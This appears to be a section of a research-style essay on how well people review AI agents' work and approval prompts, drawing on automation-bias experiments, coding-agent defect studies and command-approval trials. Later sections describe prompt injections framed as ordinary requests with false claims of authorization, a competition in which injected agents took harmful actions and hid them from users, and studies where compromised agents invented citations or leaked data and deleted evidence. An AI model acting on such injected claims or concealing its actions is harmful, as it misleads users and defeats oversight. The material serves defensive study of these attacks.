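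The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rates, a chance at the reward would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People who saw more failures were therefore more cautious, but by much less than the difference in the tool's record justified. Some may have bid low because they doubted they could write good instructions for the tool.

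Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids did not differ significantly (23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones). Participants learned of every failure in the experiment, whereas a bookkeeper who never learns that an agent sent a payment to the wrong account has no reason to trust it less.

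### What carries over to approval prompts

None of these experiments varied how convincing the errors were:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the errors were like |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight task | Whether people had an aid, and whether it was right | Silence or advice that accurate instruments contradicted |
| Skitka, crews | Training, crew size and a "Verify" label | The same kinds of error in every group |
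| Dratsch and colleagues | Whether the suggestion was right, and the reader's experience | Wrong ratings, with no comparison by believability |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether people saw the AI's findings, and the reader's experience | Normal features that resemble aneurysms |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Access to AI predictions and contextual information | Errors in the AI's predictions |
| Wolfe and colleagues | How often a target appeared | Missed tools, with no automated advice |
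| Goulas and colleagues | The supposed source of the grade and the direction of the error | Always three points, with a list that revealed the right grade |
| Xu and colleagues | The kind of help people received | The AI's own wrong answers |
| Anthis and colleagues | The number of errors and the difficulty of the task | Failed diagrams, which the researchers disclosed |

The pilots' false fire warning also came in only one version. The automation bias experiments show that people often accept wrong advice, but not how much more often they accept it when it resembles the right advice. The experiment by Wen and colleagues described in the previous section comes closer to measuring this, because it compared a model's wrong answers before and after training had made them more persuasive.

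These experiments also provide little evidence about whether reviewers miss the most harmful errors, because none compared mild and severe mistakes of the same kind. The closest comparison is between the harsh and lenient grades, but these were wrong by the same number of points and differed in who benefited from the error.

Some findings should still carry over. People in the flight task followed the aid even though they had accurate gauges in front of them, so a firm should not assume that a bookkeeper will catch two swapped digits because both account numbers are on the screen. The omission errors suggest a similar risk for firms that screen payments with software, where staff may miss problems that the software does not flag.

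The miss rates themselves should not carry over. The students in the flight task had to watch gauges while steering, whereas a bookkeeper can usually stop and think. But the students also had a reliable source to check the aid's advice against, which many approval prompts don't provide. The experiments don't show which difference matters more. A firm could borrow the flight task's design by having some staff prepare the same payments from the original invoices without seeing the agent's version. If they enter an account number correctly where reviewers approved the agent's wrong one, the firm will know that the error was catchable and that the agent's proposal, or the way the prompt presented it, made the reviewers miss it.

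## Experiments on reviewing an agent's work

The automation bias experiments mostly gave people advice to follow or ignore. Two experiments from 2026 had people review an agent's work, and their results seem to conflict. In one, programmers reviewed an agent's code carefully but still missed most of the defects that gave no sign of failure. In the other, most people approved a command whose danger should have been obvious to anyone who read it.

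### Defects that passed the checks

In October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues reported an experiment in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its changes straight into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They could submit a program only once it passed automated checks, and the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

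The researchers decided in advance what the agent would write. In each round of three tasks, one program was correct, one had a silent defect that passed the checks, and one had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could not finish a task until the checks passed, so they had to deal with the visible failures. Their success with those therefore can't be fairly compared with their success with silent defects.

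Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). Few of the failures came from a complete lack of checking, because in 65 of the 71 cases the participant did something beyond the required checks. The 43 unfixed defects got through at different points:

| Where the checking broke down | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
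| The participant checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The participant tested a sensible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One program added up gym members' charges, and its silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero, but participants had to suspect the refunds before they would think of that test. Most of these participants examined the work, but in a way that could not reveal the error.

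The last row of the table matters less for approval prompts. A bookkeeper who sees that an account number is wrong can refuse the payment without knowing the right number. Participants recognized or fixed the defect in 32 of 71 cases, or 45%.

### Six defects, six catch rates

The overall rate hides large differences between the tasks:

| Program | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
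| Attendance list | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment status | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

Each rate is rough because about a dozen people did each task, but the range from 8% to 75% suggests that the label "silent" is a poor predictor of how often people will miss an error. The researchers did not see this difference when they tried out the tasks beforehand. A firm that relies on judgment alone to rate how hard errors are to detect could easily miss it too.

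Participants' confidence was not a guide to whether they had failed, either. Average confidence for the six tasks ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. All 43 failures had confidence ratings, and 34 of them (79%) were rated 4 or 5. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore have identified few of the bad approvals.

The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

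Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to recognize the defect. This is encouraging for firms that can tell reviewers what they missed, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

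A visible failure might also put people on guard. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from just six people. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. The result justifies a larger experiment but does not establish that one success makes reviewers careless.

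### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published a much larger trial in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and a caption on its chart of the results describes them as developers. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine approval prompt. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

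The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, which other tests later in this account examine further, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check alone stopped 800 commands, and the testers alone stopped 6, which leaves 137 that both stopped and 110 that neither did:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
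| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers were also more likely to miss the commands that the check missed. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed. If the misses had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, not 6. Perhaps some of these commands had fewer warning signs that people or software could detect. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

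The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If they had refused commands at the early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179, only 36 more than they did.

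Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was randomized. People who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start, for example by giving the agent more to do and watching it less closely.

Anthropic published the trial when it announced that the automated check would become the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. It also did not report how often the testers or the check raised false alarms, and a reviewer who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

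### Obvious errors and unread prompts

Most of the testers did not stop the dangerous commands. If people missed errors only because the errors looked right, the testers should have stopped nearly all of these commands. This result challenges a simple reading of the programming experiment, since making a defect visible can help only if the reviewer looks at the work.

How hard an error is to detect depends on the reviewer as well as the error. The dangerous commands probably looked little like routine ones, but the testers in these sessions were very likely to miss them. A firm that rated such a command as easy to detect based on its text would have greatly overestimated the protection its reviewers provided.

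The most natural explanation is that many testers didn't read the prompt. If everyone who read the command recognized the danger and refused, only 13.6% of testers read it. If half of those who read it refused, about 27% read it. Clearer wording could help testers who read the command but didn't refuse, but it wouldn't help those who didn't read it.

Anthropic did not measure whether testers read the command, so the trial cannot show which explanation is right. Some testers may have read it and approved it anyway, because the test environment was disposable and they had nothing of their own to lose. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission requests from AI agents, provides a little evidence that people skip such prompts. Only 3 of its 16 participants said they read the requests carefully.

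It would be a mistake to conclude from 39% and 13.6% that people catch subtle defects more easily than glaring ones. The experiments differed in almost everything that affects the rate:

| | Programming experiment | Command trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 36, with two silent defects each | 1,053, with one dangerous command each |
| What they reviewed | A finished program | A command before it ran |
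| How often something was wrong | In two of every three programs | In one prompt per session |
| What counted as success | Fixing the defect | Refusing the command |
| What they risked | Little, on short laboratory tasks | Little, in a test environment |
| Success rate | 39% | 13.6% |

Some of these differences would push the rates in opposite directions. Participants in the programming experiment had to repair a defect, which is harder than refusing it, but they knew that evaluating the program was part of their job, and they met errors often. Each prompt interrupted the testers' other work, and almost all the prompts were harmless. In the luggage experiment described earlier, rarity alone made people miss a much larger share of the tools.

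The low stakes affect both experiments. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt too unimportant to be worth much effort. Bookkeepers who are paying real money might check more carefully. But people often behave better when they know somebody is evaluating them, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what participants did at every step, so their experiment shows where a serious attempt at checking can fail, but not how often people make such an attempt in ordinary work. Anthropic's trial is better suited to that question because the dangerous command appeared unannounced among routine prompts. However, it recorded only whether people approved or refused, so it can't show why they approved. To compare subtle and glaring errors directly, researchers would have to put both kinds into otherwise identical sessions and record whether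 people read the prompt.

### Catches counted against false alarms

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people accepted wrong work and how often they rejected correct work. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope people will be able to check an AI's code by reading a few assertions instead of the whole program. This will work only if people can tell when an assertion is wrong.

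In one experiment, 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions about short functions. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect assertions, so errors were far more common than they would be in most approval prompts. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a threshold of about 0.3 under the formulas given earlier. Even Ben, the invented reviewer who struggled to tell wrong payments from right ones, had a higher sensitivity, at 1.3. The programmers were somewhat reluctant to object, but their main problem was that correct and incorrect assertions looked much alike to them. Urging them to be more suspicious would have led them to reject many more correct assertions as well.

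The differences between functions were again very large. One function takes two lists and returns the items they share, each once and in order. Its incorrect assertion looks reasonable but goes wrong when an item appears twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

For a function about matching parentheses, the pattern reversed. Programmers rejected the incorrect assertion 82% of the time, but they also rejected the correct one 82% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. Counting only catches would have made this error look like one of the easiest to detect.

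Programmers who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 seconds for those who rejected it. Interviews with ten more programmers, who thought aloud as they worked, suggest that people who judged an assertion wrong often spent the extra time working through an example that would make it fail. They usually did this to confirm a suspicion they already had. A convincing error raises no suspicion, so people may never try the example that would expose it. Some of the programmers missed the billing defect in much the same way.

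Programmers were no more accurate with a comment describing the assertion than without one, even when the comment was exact. They did worse when the comment left out part of what the assertion required than when it was exact, with 54% of judgments correct, and these incomplete comments made them more confident than having no comment at all. The approval prompt "Pay $4,800 to Marlow Paper?" is likewise accurate but incomplete.

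Kaufman and colleagues set out to study comments and did not expect the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, so their analysis of it was exploratory. They also found no link between experience and accuracy. This is somewhat at odds with the result for silent defects, where skilled programmers did better, but that result is based on few people at either end of the scale.

### Larger errors

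Unlike these programming experiments, a test in *EduPanel* (2026) varied the size of the errors. The paper describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts reviewed the system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

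Here the experts missed larger errors less often, whereas people fear that reviewers will miss the more dangerous actions more often. But if there were equal numbers of two-, three- and four-point errors, and harm grew in proportion to error size, the experts would still miss 58% of the errors and 55% of the harm.

Findings about ratings also may not generalize to payments. The larger the error in a rating, the less the rating looks like the right answer. But swapping two digits in an account number can misdirect as much money as entering a completely different number, even though it looks almost correct. Whether severe errors are easier to catch therefore depends on whether reviewers can see how severe they are.

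### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by pre-ticking a box that shares their data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 such sites, each with a different trick. Each of their 22 participants used eight of the sites alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight.

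The supervisors watched recordings of the agent at work and read a text description of its plan. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal. Tang and colleagues write that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising. Their detailed results are a little less favorable, with supervised runs doing better in ten tasks, tying at 100% in four, and doing worse in two.

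The comparison is with people working alone, so some of the improvement may belong to the agent. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had resisted the tricks better than five other agents. When they tested it without participants, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Averaging their results separately for these two groups gives:

| What Operator did in the earlier test | Sites | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
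|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation | 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask | 5 | 33% | 54% |

On the 11 sites, a supervisor mostly needed to let a good run continue. On the other five, the agent handed the decision to a person, which is closer to an approval prompt. People did better on these five than when they worked alone, but they still failed almost half the time. They did worst on a site that made an optional registration look required, where only a quarter avoided the trick. Some participants thought it was normal to have to create an account, so the request didn't seem wrong to them.

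People also avoided some tricks without recognizing them. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this counted as success. Every site contained a trick, so the experiment could not measure how often the same caution would have stopped a harmless task.

Supervisors reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item on the page that the agent had selected. A bookkeeper whose prompt shows only the payment the agent has prepared may likewise have no reason to think about the email the payment came from.

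Live web agents cause similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once with an agent that showed its steps and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer despite the participant's involvement. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart on the screen held only two.

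In follow-up studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Agents can also influence people when no answer is clearly wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an agent that favored a randomly chosen option on decisions with two defensible answers. The analysts chose the option it favored 86% of the time.

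A reasonable process is weak evidence that a particular result is right. The agent that altered the invoice opened the correct email, read the correct attachment and prepared a payment to the correct supplier. A bookkeeper who judged it by those steps would approve the payment, because the only error is in a number the agent copied.

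## Prompt injections worded as ordinary tasks

An attacker can get a bad payment in front of the bookkeeper without making the agent behave strangely. Early prompt injections were often blunt orders to disregard the user, and a filter could look for that wording. A less conspicuous injection makes a request that would be proper if one claim in it were true. For example, an email might say that Marlow Paper has a new bank account and that the firm's owner has approved the change. The agent should update the payment file if the owner did approve it, but an attacker could send the same email when nobody has.

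OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how real attacks shifted to social engineering, or manipulating someone with a believable story, as models became better at ignoring planted commands. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, filters that screen incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks like this because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

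The user's request is part of that context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that includes an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The instruction is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only text to summarize if the user asked for a summary.

### Judging an action by its context

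Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, build a general account on this point. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting. A patient's test results may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer, although the information is the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the theory's five elements to an agent's actions. For the email about the new bank account, the elements would be:

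| Element | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | Marlow Paper, or someone posing as it |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever holds the new account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The firm's and the supplier's |
| Type of information | What data or action does it involve? | An account number, and later a payment |
| Authority | What permits the action? | The owner's supposed approval |

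The theory's term for the last element is the transmission principle. An attacker can succeed by getting the agent to accept a false answer to just one of these questions. Older attacks also work this way, since a fake system message gives a false answer about the sender.

An agent that answers all five correctly still has to decide whether the action is legitimate. Someone might email the agent to say that an important client will leave unless it confirms a meeting. Confirming serves the user if the claim is true, but the same claim is an attack if the sender made it up.

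Agents can also confuse permissions when nobody is attacking them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for both an authorized internal task and an unauthorized message to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said explicitly that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A firm can therefore prevent some of these errors by stating limits that might seem obvious.

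### The paired email test

To test existing filters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that a person or policy had already authorized the user's email assistant to act. In the other, the clause was neutral, for instance saying that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

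They ran all 8,400 emails through two of Meta's classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which score each email by how likely it is to be an attack. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen email with the false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43, which means it scored the neutral email higher slightly more often than not. Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59.

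The two classifiers did not react to claims of authority, which is unsurprising because their developers trained them to find other things. A classifier trained on these pairs could probably learn to recognize such claims, but it would then also flag the many honest emails that mention a real approval, because the wording doesn't show whether the approval happened.

The researchers also tested two models as email assistants, Llama 3.3 and SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training to resist prompt injection. In half of the tests, the user had asked only for a summary or something similar, so the assistant was not supposed to send a reply. In the other half, the user had authorized replies.

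| Model | User authorized | Replies sent, neutral email | Replies sent, email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Reading only | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign | Reading only | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | Replies | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | Replies | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim raised the rate of unauthorized replies by only three or four percentage points. Most of these replies happened because the models ignored the limits of the user's request, and the model with security training did so more often.

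Fewer than 1% of such emails worked as first written against a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when a second copy of the model repeatedly revised the emails using feedback, at least one version worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The successful emails often made a claim of permission look like the user's own words.

The agent in this test had instructions to act without asking the user. An approval prompt might have stopped many of these attacks, because users can usually remember whether they gave a permission. However, the prompt would have to show the claim that permission had been given, since a user who saw only the outgoing reply would have no reason to think about who had supposedly authorized it. Even then, a bookkeeper may not know whether the owner approved a new account for Marlow Paper.

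### Why no fixed rule is enough

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always invent a context in which the forbidden action would be appropriate. A rule that allows the action in that context lets the attack through, while a rule that forbids it also blocks people who are really in that situation.

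An appendix proves a narrower version. Suppose the email about the new bank account is honest in one case and fraudulent in another, and the agent has exactly the same information in both. Whatever rule it follows, the agent must update the account with the same probability, q, in both cases. It carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − q. These two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. If the rule involves no randomness, one is 100%.

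The proof does not depend on how intelligent the agent is, and it applies equally to a bookkeeper with the same information. The evidence is equally likely whether the action is right or wrong, so the firm can only approve all such requests or hold them all, whichever costs less. If each fraud loses $10,000 and each delay costs $20, the firm should hold them all when more than about one in 500 is fraudulent.

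The proof only shows what happens if an honest and a fraudulent request look identical, not that such a pair exists in every workplace. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. They also claim more broadly that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each means of verification covers only some of them. This is a plausible judgment about the world, but it does not follow from the proof.

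### Verifying claims and limiting powers

One reply to the argument is that agents shouldn't have to judge claims from the text at all. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, a 2026 paper, points out that text alone cannot show whether it came from an authenticated source, which limits what better text classifiers can achieve. Software outside the model could check who sent a message and what the user is allowed to do.

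*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm's files and messages. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a member of staff. Above the memo, the software adds a label identifying its author as either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. The agent should send the list in the first case and refuse in the second. Other pairs changed the user's permissions instead of the author. A model passed a pair only if it got both scenarios right.

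Without labels or lists of permissions, the two halves of each pair were identical, as in the proof. Ten leading models passed 5.8% of pairs on average, and only because their answers varied by chance. A model that acts with probability q on identical inputs passes with probability q × (1 − q), which is at most 25%. In 55% of pairs, the models carried out both requests.

With the labels and permissions, the average rose to 49%. Siu and colleagues calculated that it would reach only 63% if the software also blocked every unauthorized action. The remaining failures were authorized requests that the models didn't complete, often because they considered the material too sensitive. Verification had removed the ambiguity, but the models still made poor use of the verified information. The models tested date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

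The test also makes verification look simpler than it often is, because a label or a permission was always enough to determine the right answer. A label can show who sent a message without showing that the message is true. If a criminal has taken over Marlow Paper's mailbox, an email with a false account number would still be labeled as coming from a verified supplier, and the firm would need to phone the supplier to check the number.

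Another response is to limit what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes believe a dishonest customer, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give. Such limits reduce the severity of the harm even if nobody recognizes the deception. But an agent that pays bills must be able to pay suppliers, so paying the altered invoice is within its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority treats only the symptom, and that limiting authority without considering untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause.

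Tighter limits block legitimate work as well as attacks. If the firm allows payments only to accounts already on file, it blocks the fraudulent change of account but also payments to every new supplier. Attackers can also exploit an agent's caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies planted content that makes an agent refuse legitimate work.

These replies narrow the impossibility argument but don't refute it. A firm can and should check a change of bank account by phone. Other claims, such as that a client is upset or that a colleague agreed to something in a meeting, may take longer to check than the task is worth. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'" When ChatGPT is about to send someone information it learned in a conversation, OpenAI either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks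 for confirmation, which again leaves a person to decide whether the action is safe.

### A competition to fool agents and hide it

A person can catch a successful injection only if they see some sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that usually required attackers to hide what they had done. An indirect injection is one that the agent finds in material it reads, not one the user types. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen.

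In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent email. A planted message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. All the harmful actions were similarly related to the agent's task, but a user who knew about them would clearly have objected.

Participants made 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at times, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for agents using tools, 3.1% for those operating a screen and 2.5% for those writing code. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

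Whether success required concealment depended on the scenario:

| What the judges checked | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The harmful action and the agent's visible reply | 32 |
| The harmful action only | 7 |
| The visible reply only | 2 |

In 34 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of the attack, so the headline rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of the attack in about 53% of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply gave no sign of the attack about 24% of the time. In the other cases, a user who read the reply might have had a chance to notice.

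However, an AI model judged the replies, so the competition does not show how many people would have missed the signs. It also doesn't measure how well ordinary wording works. The most successful strategies included planting fake reasoning and threatening the agent with penalties. The agent's reply looked ordinary, but a person who saw the injected text would probably find it odd.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually lack this information. The organizers also turned off the filters that some companies add to their models. The models date from late 2025, and the agents never stopped to ask for approval.

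### What 303 people noticed

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace in which people complete tasks with an AI agent that an attacker has compromised. They recruited 303 participants online, most of whom regularly used AI. Each participant did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The instructions encouraged participants to focus on the work as they naturally would and did not reveal that the study was about attacks.

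The agent ran on GPT-4o, and in advance testing the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly everyone should have received a manipulated result. The tasks differed in what the participant had to accept:

| Task | What the attack did | What the participant accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Added an odd spelling | A document |
| Choose a job candidate | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications | A recommendation |
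| Report on a patient's depression questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high score | A report |
| Assess a candidate's code | Distorted the assessment | An assessment |
| Answer a question with sources | Turned off web search and led the agent to invent citations | An answer |
| Find a software package to add | Recommended a malicious package | Advice |
| Choose a ride | Added $10 to a competitor's price | A comparison |
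| Book an appointment and a flight | Put private health details in the flight booking | An action |
| Review and answer email | Sent personal data to the attacker and deleted the evidence | An action |

Seven of the tasks involved accepting an answer or a piece of work, and two involved actions by the agent. Even for those two, the paper doesn't describe a prompt that showed the harmful step and asked the participant to allow it, so the study is better evidence about accepting an agent's work than about answering approval prompts.

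Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. Among participants who received the weakest of three warnings, 8.6% perceived the attack by this measure, but only 2.7% also correctly described what had gone wrong.

The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, not of people. The paper also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, which makes sense if most of them noticed something in only one or two of their three tasks.

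For an approval prompt, the more relevant figure might lie between 8.6% and 2.7%. The bookkeeper doesn't need to understand an attack to refuse a payment, so 2.7% may be too low. But someone who answered "unsure" might have been thinking of something unrelated to the attack, and might have accepted the result anyway. Every task in the study included an attack, so the results don't show how often people would have reported something unusual when nothing was wrong.

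Before the tasks, about 75% of participants were confident that they could recognize problems with AI, but those with high confidence perceived attacks at nearly the same rate as the rest (8.0% and 8.9%). Participants who trusted the agent's output less during a task perceived attacks much more often (23% compared with 7%). Li and colleagues treat trust as a cause of missed attacks, but it could easily be an effect, because someone who notices a strange result will trust it less.

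More harmful attacks were not reliably easier to notice. Participants rated the false medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but perceived only 7.3% of those attacks. Across all nine tasks, Li and colleagues found that people perceived the attacks they rated as more severe somewhat more often. This is only weak evidence against the fear that people miss the worst errors most, because there were just nine tasks and they differed in many ways. The severity question revealed the manipulation, so the ratings don't show that participants understood the danger while they were working.

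Attacks may be especially easy to hide in an agent's work because the user asked for that work. On the Phish Scale described earlier, a phishing email is harder to recognize when it fits the recipient's job, and an agent's output nearly always fits the user's. One participant admitted to checking only the first few results and trusting the rest once those matched.

### Experts and warnings

Li and colleagues compared three warnings. The first was a notice at the start of the session, which only 24% of people who received it remembered seeing. The second was a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies. The third was an alert that stopped the participant's work when the agent's output was suspicious, and that the participant had to acknowledge. The table shows how often people perceived an attack:

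| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The professionals did slightly worse in every row, and the gap was wider in the tasks closest to their work. None of them noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of other participants, and 9.1% noticed the distorted code assessment, compared with 13.5% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the output and take the process behind it for granted.

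That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The three- or four-point gaps in the table could easily be chance in groups of this size. "Expert" here means someone with advanced computing skills, so we can't infer much from the result about how an experienced bookkeeper would handle a payment. Experience clearly helped in the mammogram experiment described earlier. It seems safer to conclude that technical skill gave no visible protection against these attacks.

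The effect of the warnings is larger, but its size is uncertain. The study had no group without a warning, and the paper reports group sizes inconsistently, as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Because every task contained an attack, the stronger warnings may only have made people more willing to call something unusual. But correct descriptions apparently rose too, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the interrupting alert, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

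How much the alert helped depended on the task:

| Task | Perceived with the notice | Perceived with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question with sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choose a ride | 7.9% | 15% |
| Review and answer email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A person can quickly look over a letter or open a cited source, but comparing travel prices or working out whether an email is genuine takes longer. In the email task, the attack had also deleted the evidence. An alert can prompt someone to examine the work, but it doesn't add information missing from the screen. Interfaces that trace an action to earlier steps are meant to provide that information.

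The researchers had also planted the attacks themselves, so they could make the alert appear when the output was suspicious. Real software may not have that advantage. A firm would need software that first recognizes the attack, and the two classifiers in the paired email test could not recognize false claims of authority. Even with a well-timed alert, people reported nothing unusual three-quarters of the time.

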